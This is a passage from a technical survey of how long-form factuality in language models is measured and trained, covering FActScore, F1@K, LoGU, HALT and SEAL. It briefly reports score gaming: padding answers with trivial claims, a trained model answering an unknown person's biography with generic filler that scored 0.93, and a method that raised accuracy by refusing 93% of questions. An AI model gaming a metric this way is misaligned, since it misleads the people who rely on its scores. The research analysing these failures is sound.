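Repeated sampling can overestimate what a model knows about a comparison, because there are only two likely answers. A model that guesses at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five tries, and UNCLE's rule would then count the answer as known. Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule would exclude nearly all random guessing, but not a model that always picks the more famous person. If that person is older in half of the pairs, the model gets those pairs right on all ten tries without knowing the other person's age.

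Fame can be a good guide in other comparisons. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examined questions about which of two things is larger. In most of its datasets, the more popular one was larger well over half of the time, but for atoms this was true only 24% of the time. No comparable test has turned up for the ages of two people, one of whom the model doesn't know. Such a test would also need separate questions about each person's age, because a correct comparison is weak evidence that the model knows both.

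## Biographies and other open-ended descriptions

When a request lists its parts, a grader can check them one by one. A request such as "Tell me a bio of this chemist" lists none, so the model selects which facts to include. If the biography doesn't mention her supervisor, a grader can't tell from the text whether the model lacks the name or just gave other facts instead.

This makes an open-ended description the hardest kind of answer to label. Researchers estimate what a model knows by asking about particular facts, but an open-ended question doesn't specify which ones. They also can't check the answer against a complete list, as they can for Germany's neighbours, because a life has no agreed number of facts. Even an accurate answer can have a serious gap. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from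 the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen.

### How FActScore works

FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, scores only what the answer contains. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model for a biography of each person on a list.
2. Set aside the responses that decline to answer.
3. Split each remaining biography into claims.
4. Check each claim against a chosen source, which for biographies is English Wikipedia.
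5. Calculate the share of claims that the source supports, and average it over the biographies.

If an answer contains T claims and the source supports S of them, its precision is P = S/T. Min and colleagues considered whole sentences too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Suppose a model writes a biography of the chemist that makes ten claims. It correctly states the five facts it knows, invents the other three, and adds her occupation and a medal she won.

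| Claims | Number | True? | In her Wikipedia article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, year of birth, birthplace, university, discovery, year of death | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Medal | 1 | Yes | No |
| Supervisor, first employer, spouse | 3 | No | No |

The biography scores 0.6 (6/10), although seven of its claims are true. Without the three invented names it would score 0.86 (6/7), and without the medal as well it would score 1, the same as the single sentence "She was a chemist."

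Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into claims and another checks them against retrieved passages. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the average human score. They were less reliable on single claims, where mistakes in opposite directions can't cancel out as they do in an average. These mistakes matter when preparing training data, because someone has to decide which claims to remove.

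### Why precision rewards saying little

Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected score from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than S/T. An answer that consists of one certain fact scores 1, so adding any less certain fact lowers its expected score. By contrast, under the per-part rule with a penalty of L = 3, adding any claim that is more than 75% likely to be true raises the expected score.

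Long biographies also tend to contain claims that are more likely to be wrong. Min and colleagues found that precision was lower in the later parts of a biography. The 2025 paper *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* attributes this mainly to models running out of facts they know and then adding more speculative details. It illustrates this with examples of different lengths.

FActScore leaves refusals out of its average. If a model scores 0.9 on five famous chemists and 0.3 on five obscure ones, its FActScore is 0.6. If it refuses to write about the obscure ones, its score is 0.9. Refusing may well be the better policy, but the score doesn't show how often the model refused. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

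These effects can be large with recent training methods. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with each of five methods meant to improve factuality. One method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Its biographies had the highest average precision, 0.37 compared with 0.35 for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims instead of 12.

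Excluding refusals can raise a model's accuracy score even when it gives fewer right answers. This happened on short questions with the published version of another method, KnowRL. In a test of 500 SimpleQA questions, it was right on 5.7% of those it answered, compared with 2.0% for the model it started from. But it declined 93% of the questions, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two.

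### F1@K and the choice of K

F1@K gives credit for the number of supported claims as well as their share. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and an automatic checker called SAFE. SAFE splits an answer into claims, replaces vague references such as "she" with names, discards claims it judges irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same measure with a different checker:

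P = S/T,  R = min(S/K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

The score is zero if S = 0. K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full marks on recall, R. The table shows how the choice of K affects four answers about the chemist.

| Answer | Precision | F1@5 | F1@20 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, supported | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Seven claims, six supported | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
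| Ten claims, six supported | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Thirty claims, fifteen supported | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The one-sentence answer scores poorly at every K. The thirty-claim answer, half of which is unsupported, rises from third place at K = 5 to first at K = 20.

When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if p > S/(T + K), which is half the current F1@K. At K = 20 the ten-claim answer scores 0.40, so even a guess with a 21% chance of being right is worth adding. The cut-off stays at or below 50% until the answer has K supported claims. After that, the score depends only on precision, which again rewards saying less. Scoring by precision alone therefore makes a model too cautious, and F1@K with a large K encourages it to guess.

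*FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 and, following SAFE, prompts the model for as many details and examples as possible. When Amatya and colleagues tested its published model, the answers averaged about 45 claims, of which 32 were supported. The F1@100 score was 0.44, and removing every unsupported claim would have raised it only to about 0.49.

Song and colleagues instead set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested on the same kind of prompt, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the study. Amatya and colleagues showed this by rescoring the same biographies with the medians of different groups of models. The untrained Llama scored 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The median was as low as 5 in one group because it included five versions of FAITH, whose answers are only a few words long.

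Using a single K also assumes that there is equally much to write about every subject. If the records of an obscure chemist's life contain only six facts, a biography that gives all six and nothing else scores just 0.46 at K = 20. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object more generally that the right number of facts depends on the question and the level of detail it requires. F1@K also doesn't depend on which facts are missing, so a biography of Mary I that left out her accession could score the same by including a minor detail about her household instead.

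### These measures in 2026

In 2023, Min and colleagues' human graders gave InstructGPT a FActScore of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity's search-based system 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* used a modified FActScore for its GPT-5 results, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses Song and colleagues' VeriScore as its main measure. According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most research on long-form factuality measures precision in this way, and much less work addresses recall.

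Scores from newer checkers still depend on the source of evidence. Amatya and colleagues found that the untrained Llama's biographies had a precision of 35% when VeriScore checked them with a web search, but only 14% with each person's Wikipedia article. Jafari and colleagues reported 8% for the same model, for biographies of different people, scored by a different judge. The source can therefore affect the score far more than the choice of training method.

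"Unsupported" also covers much more than "false". Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, two annotators labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A training method that deletes every unsupported claim would therefore delete a fair number of true ones.

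### Trivial claims that pad the score

A model can raise its precision by repeating what is obviously true. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to state an obvious fact about the footballer Adil Rami several times in different words. It wrote that he is a professional football player, belongs to a football squad and plays in a football league. They found that models trained to write this way can exceed 80% precision while conveying almost nothing. If the chemist's biography gained ten sentences such as "She was a scientist", its score would rise from 0.6 (6/10) to 0.8 (16/20).

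Their remedy, CORE, selects which claims to count before the check. It never counts two claims if one follows from the other, so it leaves out "She was a scientist" if it counts "She was a chemist". It gives each claim a weight of −log p, where p is the claim's probability given only statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "she is a person". A claim with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.001 gets 6.9. Of the sets of claims that follow the rule, CORE chooses the one with the highest total weight.

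Repetition seems to be a minor problem in ordinary answers. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied CORE to several sets of claims, FActScore changed by no more than two percent on all but one set, where it fell by almost four percent. Padding becomes more serious when training rewards a model for supported claims. In one of Amatya and colleagues' runs, a model asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward.

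Filtering out claims that were irrelevant to the request lowered precision by four to seven percentage points for the methods that wrote full-length biographies. Some of that drop comes from the filter's mistakes, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim.

### Vague statements and hedges

A vague claim can be as safe to make as a trivial one. For example, "She worked with several leading scientists" is hard to disprove but tells the reader very little. VeriScore is designed to extract only claims that are specific enough to verify, but some claims in Song and colleagues' human study were still too general to check, and VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported. Vagueness can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the checker.

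Checkers can also mishandle hedges. If a checker turns "She may have studied in Leipzig" into "She studied in Leipzig", it treats justified doubt as a definite claim. If it discards the sentence, the answer gets no credit for expressing doubt. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) notes that factuality checks often don't account for hedging or deliberate imprecision.

One solution is to measure how much information an answer retains as well as how accurate it is. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) treats less specific wording as giving up information to gain accuracy. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness can make weak systems appear trustworthy, and recommends reporting how much specificity an answer retains alongside its precision. Hedges need to be treated separately, because they keep the specific fact and change only the confidence expressed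 in it.

### Two people in one biography

Specific, true claims can together form a false biography. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of Dick Hanley, written by a Llama model, that gives the birth date of a swimmer and the death date of an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it combines two people.

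Chiang and Lee's measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group with one person in Wikipedia and checks it against that person's page alone. If a biography clearly separates the swimmer from the football figure, each gets his own group and the score doesn't drop.

They tested this with names shared by several people, giving the models search results that could include more than one of them. Human graders scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

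| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore, so the correction changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so these gaps would be smaller for a random sample of people. The method also needs a source that separates people with the same name. Wikipedia does this with separate pages, but a general web search doesn't.

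### Three ways to decide what is missing

None of these corrections detects omissions. Detecting them requires a list of what the biography should contain, which researchers have drawn from the question, a reference text, or the model's own knowledge.

**Fixing the parts in the question.** UNCLE and the dataset by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues name the required parts in the question. The biography task of *LongWeave* (2025) instead gives a fixed list of target facts to a judge, which marks each one as present or absent. In both approaches, omitting a listed fact counts as a failure. An invented detail, such as a medal, counts as one only if the grader also checks claims outside the list. Naming the parts in the question also makes the task easier in one respect, because the model no longer has to select the important facts.

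Jafari and colleagues measure recall against a reference set of facts, which they build by retrieving documents about the subject, extracting the facts and merging duplicates. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers. A judge model also rates each fact's relevance and importance, and a weighted version of recall uses these ratings so that omitting a major discovery lowers the score more than omitting a spouse's name. Suppose the reference set has eight facts about a chemist, and the discovery has a weight of 1 while the other seven, including the spouse's name, have a weight of 0.25 each. A biography that omits only the discovery has a weighted recall of 64%, while one that omits only the spouse's name has 91%. Without weights, both would have 87.5%.

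This standard counts every reference fact the answer leaves out as a failure, even if the model could not have known it. The standard also depends heavily on retrieval. Among the six models tested, the highest recall for biographies was 10.9%, or little more than one of the average 11.4 reference facts per person. A biography with so few basic facts would be surprisingly bad, so the low figure probably reflects how the reference facts were chosen and matched as much as what the models omitted.

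**Counting only what the model can produce.** Under this standard, an omitted fact is a failure only if the model knows it. FAITH applies a similar standard to short questions by measuring precision only on those it estimates the model can answer. Used alone, such a measure doesn't penalize a model for guessing when it doesn't know the answer. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, FAITH classified 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the dataset, but the trained model almost never refused one. Its guesses on those questions didn't affect its precision on the known ones. The standard is also easier to meet for a model that knows less, since one that knows a single fact about the chemist can meet it with one sentence.

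The table shows how the three standards apply to the chemist's biography. In this example, the question or the reference text includes her supervisor and university, and the model knows only the university.

| Standard | Supervisor omitted | University omitted | Medal invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts fixed in the question | Failure, unless the answer admits the gap | Failure | Missed without a separate check |
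| Reference text | Failure | Failure | Missed by recall, caught by precision |
| The model's own knowledge | No failure | Failure | Missed without a separate check |

When a biography lacks a fact, only the model's own knowledge shows whether the model didn't know the fact or left it out, so that knowledge is the most useful standard for training a model to abstain. But researchers can't use it to list the facts a biography could include, because they can only test a model on facts they have already identified. They could take the facts from a reference text and test the model on each one separately, much as UNCLE does with Wikidata. They could then request a biography without specifying which facts to include and see which known facts the model leaves out.

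Leaving out a known fact isn't always a mistake, because a three-sentence biography has to omit most of what the model knows. A fair test would have to specify the length and weight facts by importance, so that omitting a scientist's main discovery counts for more than omitting the name of their spouse.

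## Training targets that keep known claims and drop or flag the rest

A checker that judges each claim in a biography can also supply training data. Developers can keep the claims in a model's own answer that pass the check and change the rest, which gives them a training target between a full answer and a refusal. A method called LoGU replaces some of the failed claims with admissions of ignorance, while HALT deletes them. A third method, SEAL, leaves the training text unchanged and lets the model reject single words in it.

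### How LoGU builds a training answer

LoGU (long-form generation with uncertainty) is the method used for the long-form training that Yang and colleagues later tested on UNCLE. It starts with the model's own answer to a request such as "Tell me a bio of this chemist". GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks each one against retrieved passages, as in FActScore.

In the ten-claim biography from the previous section, the checker accepts the six claims that Wikipedia supports and rejects the other four: the invented supervisor, employer and spouse, and the real medal.

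GPT-4o then rewrites some of the rejected claims as specific admissions. For example, the sentence naming the supervisor becomes "I am not sure who supervised her doctorate". To keep the text readable, Yang and colleagues limit admissions to 20% of the claims, or one for every four accepted claims. Six accepted claims allow one and a half admissions, so in practice one or two. If only the supervisor claim is randomly chosen, the finished target contains six facts and one admission, and omits the employer, the spouse and the medal. GPT-4o joins the claims into prose, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result. They create up to five versions of each answer, with different admissions.

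The second stage is preference training (DPO). Yang and colleagues build a bad answer by reversing the procedure: it keeps the rejected claims and expresses needless doubt about a few accepted ones. For the chemist, it would contain the four rejected claims and perhaps "I am not sure where she was born". The training ranks the good answer above the original and the original above the bad one.

The bad answer is meant to teach the model not to express doubt about known facts. But as the paper defines it, the bad answer omits the other five accepted facts, so it differs from the good answer in almost every sentence. A model could learn the ranking just from which answer contains more true facts. In a stricter pair, both answers would contain the same claims and differ only in which claim they mark as doubtful.

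### What LoGU gains and loses on biographies

LoGU greatly reduces the number of false claims, but it also removes many true ones. The table gives averages per biography.

| Model and training | Correctness | True claims | False claims | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 51.9% | about 22 | 20.4 | none counted |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning | 58.5% | about 16 | 11.5 | not reported |
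| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning and DPO | 71.4% | about 12 | 4.8 | not reported |
| Mistral-7B, none | 38.8% | 17.7 | 27.9 | none counted |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning | 54.5% | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning and DPO | 65.4% | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

Yang and colleagues report counts of true claims only for Mistral. The Llama figures follow from

true claims = false claims × correctness / (1 − correctness),

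which reproduces all three Mistral counts to within 0.1. Llama therefore lost about ten true claims per biography, or 45% of them, and Mistral lost 31%.

The paper nevertheless states that the training keeps answers comprehensive, citing their length and total number of claims, which stayed roughly the same on two other datasets. It acknowledges that biographies became much shorter and suggests that the loss of false claims may explain this. That loss explains most of the shortening, but the biographies also lost true claims. The totals also count admissions as claims. On LongFact, Mistral's answers went from 28.4 true claims to 21.8 and gained 5.4 admissions, so they were about as long as before but contained less information. The paper doesn't report recall because its datasets have no reference answers.

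Whether it is worth losing true claims to avoid false ones depends on L, the penalty for a false claim relative to the reward for a true one. On biographies, the trained Llama scores better than the untrained one if L exceeds 0.64, and the trained Mistral does if L exceeds 0.25. On LongFact, where 86% of Mistral's claims were correct before training, training removed 6.6 true claims and 2.5 false ones, so L would have to exceed 2.7 for the score to improve. Even after training, neither model's biographies reach the 75% correctness that L = 3 requires.

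Most of the improvement comes from omitting false claims without comment. Mistral's false claims fell by 21.4 per biography, but its answers contain only 6.3 admissions of uncertainty, so at least 15 of those claims were dropped without one, as we would expect from targets that drop most of the rejected claims. An experiment with preference training alone supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues found that these models don't express uncertainty effectively, yet their biographies, at 74.8% correct for Llama and 68.7% for Mistral, were more accurate than those from the full method. The admissions may be useful to readers, but they weren't necessary for the gain in accuracy.

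### HALT: delete the claim or stop at the first error

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar et al., 2026) trains a model to give only content that it can produce correctly. The 2025 preprint describes the full procedure. First, a model with no fine-tuning is given four worked examples and answers the request. Another program then splits the answer into fragments, and Llama-3-405B, a much larger model, checks them against reference material, which for biographies is the person's whole Wikipedia article.

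The procedure treats the claims in a biography as independent, so it deletes the false ones and keeps the rest. The target for the chemist would list the six facts that Wikipedia supports and give no sign that anything is missing. The target becomes "Unsure from here" only if every claim fails. In mathematics and code, each step relies on earlier ones, so the procedure cuts the answer at the first error and replaces everything that follows with "Unsure from here".

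Franzmeyer and colleagues control the balance between correctness and completeness by choosing which answer to edit. They sample five answers to each request and rank them by the share of fragments that are correct. Editing one of the worse answers produces a short target and a cautious model, while editing one of the better answers produces a fuller target and a bolder model. (The preprint's formula picks the second, third and fourth answers from the bottom, whereas its description of the experiment has the third, fourth and fifth.)

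For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the most cautious target contains only the date of his death. The middle target adds his approximate year of birth and the fact that he was a Christian saint, and the least cautious also gives his feast day in the Eastern Orthodox Church. Across the datasets, changing the setting raised or lowered the correctness of Llama-3-70B by about 17%.

They then trained one Llama-3-70B model on equal amounts of biography writing, mathematics, medicine and coding, using the most cautious setting. Its average correctness was 87%, compared with 51% for a model fine-tuned on the reference answers. Its completeness was 25%. The conference abstract puts this at 53% of the completeness of standard fine-tuning, which implies about 47% for the standard model. (The preprint's introduction gives completeness as 51%, apparently confusing the relative figure with the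 absolute one.)

From these averages, we can estimate that for every 100 facts or steps wanted, the standard model gives about 47 correct and 45 wrong, and the HALT model gives about 25 correct and 4 wrong. With a penalty of L = 3, the HALT model scores about +14 and the standard model about −89. This calculation pools the four domains and counts each step of a proof as a separate claim, so it shows only that the HALT model would clearly beat a refusal under this rule.

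### HALT compared with whole-question refusals

The preprint also compares HALT with Cheng and colleagues' Idk training, which teaches a model either to answer a request completely or to refuse it. This is the most direct comparison available of question-level and claim-level targets on biographies. The table gives F1 scores. The left half measures completeness against the number of claims in the reference biography, and the right half against the number of true claims in the untrained model's own answer.

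| Model | Reference: standard | Reference: Idk | Reference: HALT | Own answer: standard | Own answer: Idk | Own answer: HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

HALT beats Idk training for three of the four models on the first measure and for all four on the second. But both measures favour methods that write full biographies and penalise HALT for deleting false claims, because, as with F1@K, guessing pays off when the score is low. At Gemma's score of 0.13, adding a claim with a 7% chance of being true is expected to raise the score.

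The second measure favours HALT because its goal is based on the same kind of answer that HALT edits to make its targets. It also sets a low goal for the weaker models. Before training, Gemma and Mistral wrote about ten claims per biography, and only 6% were true, so the goal is around 0.6 true claims per person, which a model can meet while telling the reader almost nothing.

The results for the two Llama models are the most convincing because HALT leads on both measures. Another comparison shows that HALT's advantage depends on which claims are removed, not just on answer length. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained models on answers with a random number of final claims removed, so that the average length matched HALT's. On the first measure, Llama-3-70B scored 0.12 with this training and 0.33 with HALT.

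The evidence is weaker on the effect of the label alone. Cheng and colleagues designed Idk training for trivia questions, and the preprint doesn't specify whether a model had to know all, most or any of a biography's claims to count as able to answer. HALT also trains on edited versions of the model's own answers, which may help regardless of how finely the answers are labeled. A cleaner experiment would use the same checked answers in both conditions and vary only the training target, with whole answers or refusals in one and edited answers in the other.

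### SEAL: rejecting single tokens

LoGU and HALT both need a checker to find the false claims before training. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, avoid this step by working with *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. Their method, SEAL, adds a special reject token to the vocabulary. Wherever the model's top prediction differs from the next token of the reference text, training moves part of the target from the reference token to the reject token:

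share moved = 0.5 × (1 − p/m),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the reference token, and m is the highest probability it gives to any token.

Suppose the reference biography says that the chemist studied in Leipzig, but the model gives Leipzig a probability of 0.1 and Berlin 0.4. The share of the target moved from Leipzig to rejection is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the model is trained towards 62.5% Leipzig and 37.5% rejection. If Leipzig had been the model's top choice, nothing would move, and an extra penalty would discourage rejection. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly towards a fact it doesn't know, while the known facts in the same sentence keep their normal targets.

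The signal does distinguish known from unknown facts, at least on short questions. Huang and colleagues turned 500 questions into unfinished sentences and looked at the model's next prediction. The reject token had a probability below 0.1 for 75.2% of the known facts, and it was among the three most likely tokens for 77.8% of the unknown ones. In running text, though, differences in wording can also cause a mismatch. A model that predicts "She was born" where the reference has "Born" will move probability to the reject token even when it has learned the facts.

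In normal use, the model never writes the reject token. It compares several possible continuations and lowers the score of those in which rejection was likely, a form of *beam search* with a penalty. The reader therefore gets an ordinary biography with no admissions. The gains in long answers are modest:

| FActScore on biographies | No fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
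| Llama-3-8B | 33.1% | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.9% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 32.3% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

SEAL recovered about 60% of the accuracy Llama lost to fine-tuning and about 30% for the other two models, but all three would have been more accurate without fine-tuning. Without it, Llama also gave more true claims per biography, 29 compared with 18. About half of Llama's gain over standard fine-tuning remained when the researchers used the SEAL-trained model without SEAL's search. The other half may be partly due to beam search itself, because the comparison models chose the most likely token at each step.

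Huang and colleagues also tested a question-level filter that keeps only biographies of popular people for training. It raised Llama's FActScore from 25.0% to 28.2% but lowered its F1 on LongFact from 64.5 to 63.1. They conclude that filtering whole examples works poorly for long answers, but their results only partly support this, since the same filter improved the LongFact scores of both Mistral models.

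SEAL can also refuse, but a refusal again covers the whole answer. When the model produces the reject token, the system discards everything before it and the model writes a refusal instead. This works for "Who wrote the lyrics?", but in the chemist's biography, a rejection at the supervisor's name would also delete the university and birthplace that the model had already given correctly.

### What the reader learns from a gap

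The per-part score is the same whether a chemist's biography omits her supervisor or includes a statement that the model can't give the name, but the reader learns more from the statement. She probably had a supervisor, and the reader needs to look elsewhere for the name. With a HALT biography, the reader can't tell whether she had a supervisor at all, since she may never have taken a doctorate.

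An admission helps only if it is specific and clearly describes the model's own ignorance. Yang and colleagues found that models only told to express uncertainty often produced remarks like "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life", whereas the trained models more often expressed doubt about a particular date. But their rewriting instructions also include phrases such as "It is not known" and "There is no information about". In one example, the original answer invents parents for Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, and the trained model instead writes that their identity "remains uncertain". Martin did name them, but a reader could easily conclude from this answer that he never did.

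Some admissions of uncertainty repeat the suspect claim. A fine-tuning example about Queen Suthida of Thailand calls the claim uncertain but adds that "some say she might have worked as a nurse", which presents the model's own guess as a rumour.

Needless doubt is another risk. To measure it, Yang and colleagues turned each specific admission into a short question and counted the admission as justified if the model got the answer wrong. By this test, 71% of the trained Llama's admissions in biographies were justified, and 81% of Mistral's. On LongFact, the figures were only 48% and 55%, so about half of the warnings readers saw there were unnecessary. But LongFact answers also had far fewer errors to doubt. About 14% of the original claims were false, so admissions placed at random would rarely have been justified, and the lower figures don't mean that the models placed their doubts less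 carefully.

When the researchers raised the share of admissions in Mistral's fine-tuning answers from 20% to 80%, the correctness of its biographies fell from 54.5% to 47.0%. Three students rated answers from the 20% setting as the most helpful and found those from the 60% setting less helpful and less fluent. These ratings are weak evidence of what ordinary readers would prefer, because the students saw every claim already marked as correct, incorrect or uncertain and had been told that uncertainty is generally better than an error on critical points.

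Two user studies tested related designs on answers with factuality assessments. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found in a study with 148 participants that removing doubtful content, or making it vague, led to more trust than highlighting it, with no loss in perceived quality. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 participants across two experiments preferred and trusted answers in which colours showed how factual each phrase was likely to be, and found them easier to check than plain text. The studies compared different sets of designs, so the results don't necessarily conflict. More trust is only an improvement if the answer deserves it. Removing a false employer from a biography makes it more trustworthy, but also removes a cue that might have led the reader to check the other claims.

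HALT can mark doubtful content instead of removing it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B to label everything from the first error onwards as uncertain in mathematics, medicine and coding. The correctness of the unmarked content improved about as much as with deletion, while the full answers remained about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning. They didn't try this with biographies, because a model could keep adding "uncertain" statements about a person forever. One way around this problem is to limit admissions of uncertainty, as LoGU does. Another is to name the parts in the question, as UNCLE does, so that only the requested facts can be marked.

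### Errors from the fact-checker

Dropping and flagging claims both depend on labels from a checker, so the checker's mistakes become part of the training target. These mistakes can train the model to state a false employer that the checker accepted, or to doubt or omit a real medal that it rejected.

One of LoGU's published preference examples contains mistakes of this kind. The original answer correctly credits the philosopher Leibniz with contributions to physics and diplomacy (he worked as a diplomat for much of his life). The preferred answer says it is "not clear" whether he contributed significantly to either. It also credits him with developing calculus and then expresses doubt about whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus". Training on this example therefore rewards the model for expressing doubt about true claims and, in one case, for contradicting itself.

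In a test on 300 biographies, HALT's checker mislabeled an average of 0.27 out of 9.58 claims per biography, or about 3%. The error rate can be higher among the claims kept for training, because only about three of the ten claims in a typical Llama-3-70B biography were true. If every error were a false claim marked as true, about one in twelve claims in the training targets would be false.

Both methods also use the same kind of checker to build the training data and to score the results. A model that learned to avoid true facts missing from Wikipedia would look more accurate in both evaluations.

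### A true claim may still be a guess

Even a perfect checker establishes only whether a claim is true, not whether the model can reliably produce it. Suppose the model names a different first employer each time someone asks, and happens to name the right one in the sampled biography. LoGU and HALT would both keep that claim. Conversely, a model that gets the university right nine times in ten may get it wrong in the sampled answer, and training would then teach it to doubt or omit a fact it usually gets right.

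These lucky guesses matter most for obscure people. Suppose a model gets known facts right 95% of the time and guesses the others correctly 10% of the time. If it knows 40 out of 100 facts, the targets will contain 38 known facts and 6 lucky guesses, so 14% of the claims are guesses. If it knows only 10, they will contain 9.5 known facts and 9 lucky guesses, so almost half are guesses. Llama-3-8B's biographies in the HALT experiments were only 13% correct, so many of the claims in its targets may be lucky guesses.

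Sampling several answers doesn't solve this, because HALT ranks whole answers, and the best one may just have the most lucky guesses. If each answer contains ten guesses with a 10% chance of being right, an answer has one correct guess on average, but the best of five has about 2.2. The cautious setting reduces the problem but doesn't identify which claims the model can repeat.

The same confusion occurs in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), which counts a short question as known if the initial model answers it correctly. Yang and colleagues come closer to testing knowledge when they judge LoGU's admissions by whether the model can answer a separate short question. But they don't use these questions to build LoGU's training data, which depends on whether a claim was true in one biography.

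Labels also lose accuracy when they come from another model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on answers written by Mistral, with admissions in place of Mistral's errors. Llama's correctness on biographies was 46.8%, compared with 58.5% when it trained on its own edited answers and 51.9% with no training. Preference training reduced the gap between the two sources of answers to about two points. Yang and colleagues suggest that using a model's own answers matters mainly for preference training, but on biographies it made a much larger difference to fine-tuning.

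The opposite approach labels claims by the model's confidence and ignores whether they are true. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six open models with up to 8 billion parameters to abstain on short questions, using only the probabilities each model gave to its own answers. The paper detected no difference between the results and those of training on correctness labels, but it leaves long answers and a formal test of equivalence to future work. This approach needs no fact-checker, but it accepts any mistake the model makes confidently.

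The two kinds of label therefore fail on different claims:

| Claim in the sampled answer | Truth label | Confidence label | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the model nearly always gives it | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| True, but a lucky guess | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| False, but the model nearly always gives it | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| False, and the model's answers vary | Drop | Drop | Drop |

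Developers could turn each claim into a short question, ask the model that question ten times, and keep the claim only if it is true and the answers usually agree with it. Before such training, a Llama biography contains about 42 claims, so this would take about 420 short answers per biography. The test would catch most lucky guesses, but it would be imperfect because a model's short and long answers don't always agree.

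Consistent errors are harder to handle. If the model always gives the same wrong spouse, nothing in its answers distinguishes that name from the birthplace it knows. Training it to answer "I am not sure whom she married" then means training it to express doubt where it shows none. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a model which can't learn such a target for the right reason will instead learn a general habit, perhaps of doubting spouses whether it knows them or not. Deleting the name without adding an admission may do less damage, but the reader then gets no warning.

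## A confidence value for each claim

When developers train a model to keep, drop or flag claims, they choose the cut-off before anyone asks a question. If the model gives a probability for each claim, readers can choose their own cut-off. Suppose the chemist's biography gives 0.95 for her university, 0.6 for her first employer and 0.2 for her supervisor. A student who wants a rough idea of her career can accept the claim about her employer, while an obituary writer can check it. Under the per-part rule, each reader picks a penalty L for errors and accepts only the claims with a probability above L/(1 + L).

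Probabilities could also solve the problem of lucky guesses. If a model's guesses are right one time in ten, a calibrated model would assign 0.1 to every guess, including the lucky ones. This only works if training rewards calibrated probabilities and the model can tell its guesses from the facts it knows.

### Three measures of confidence

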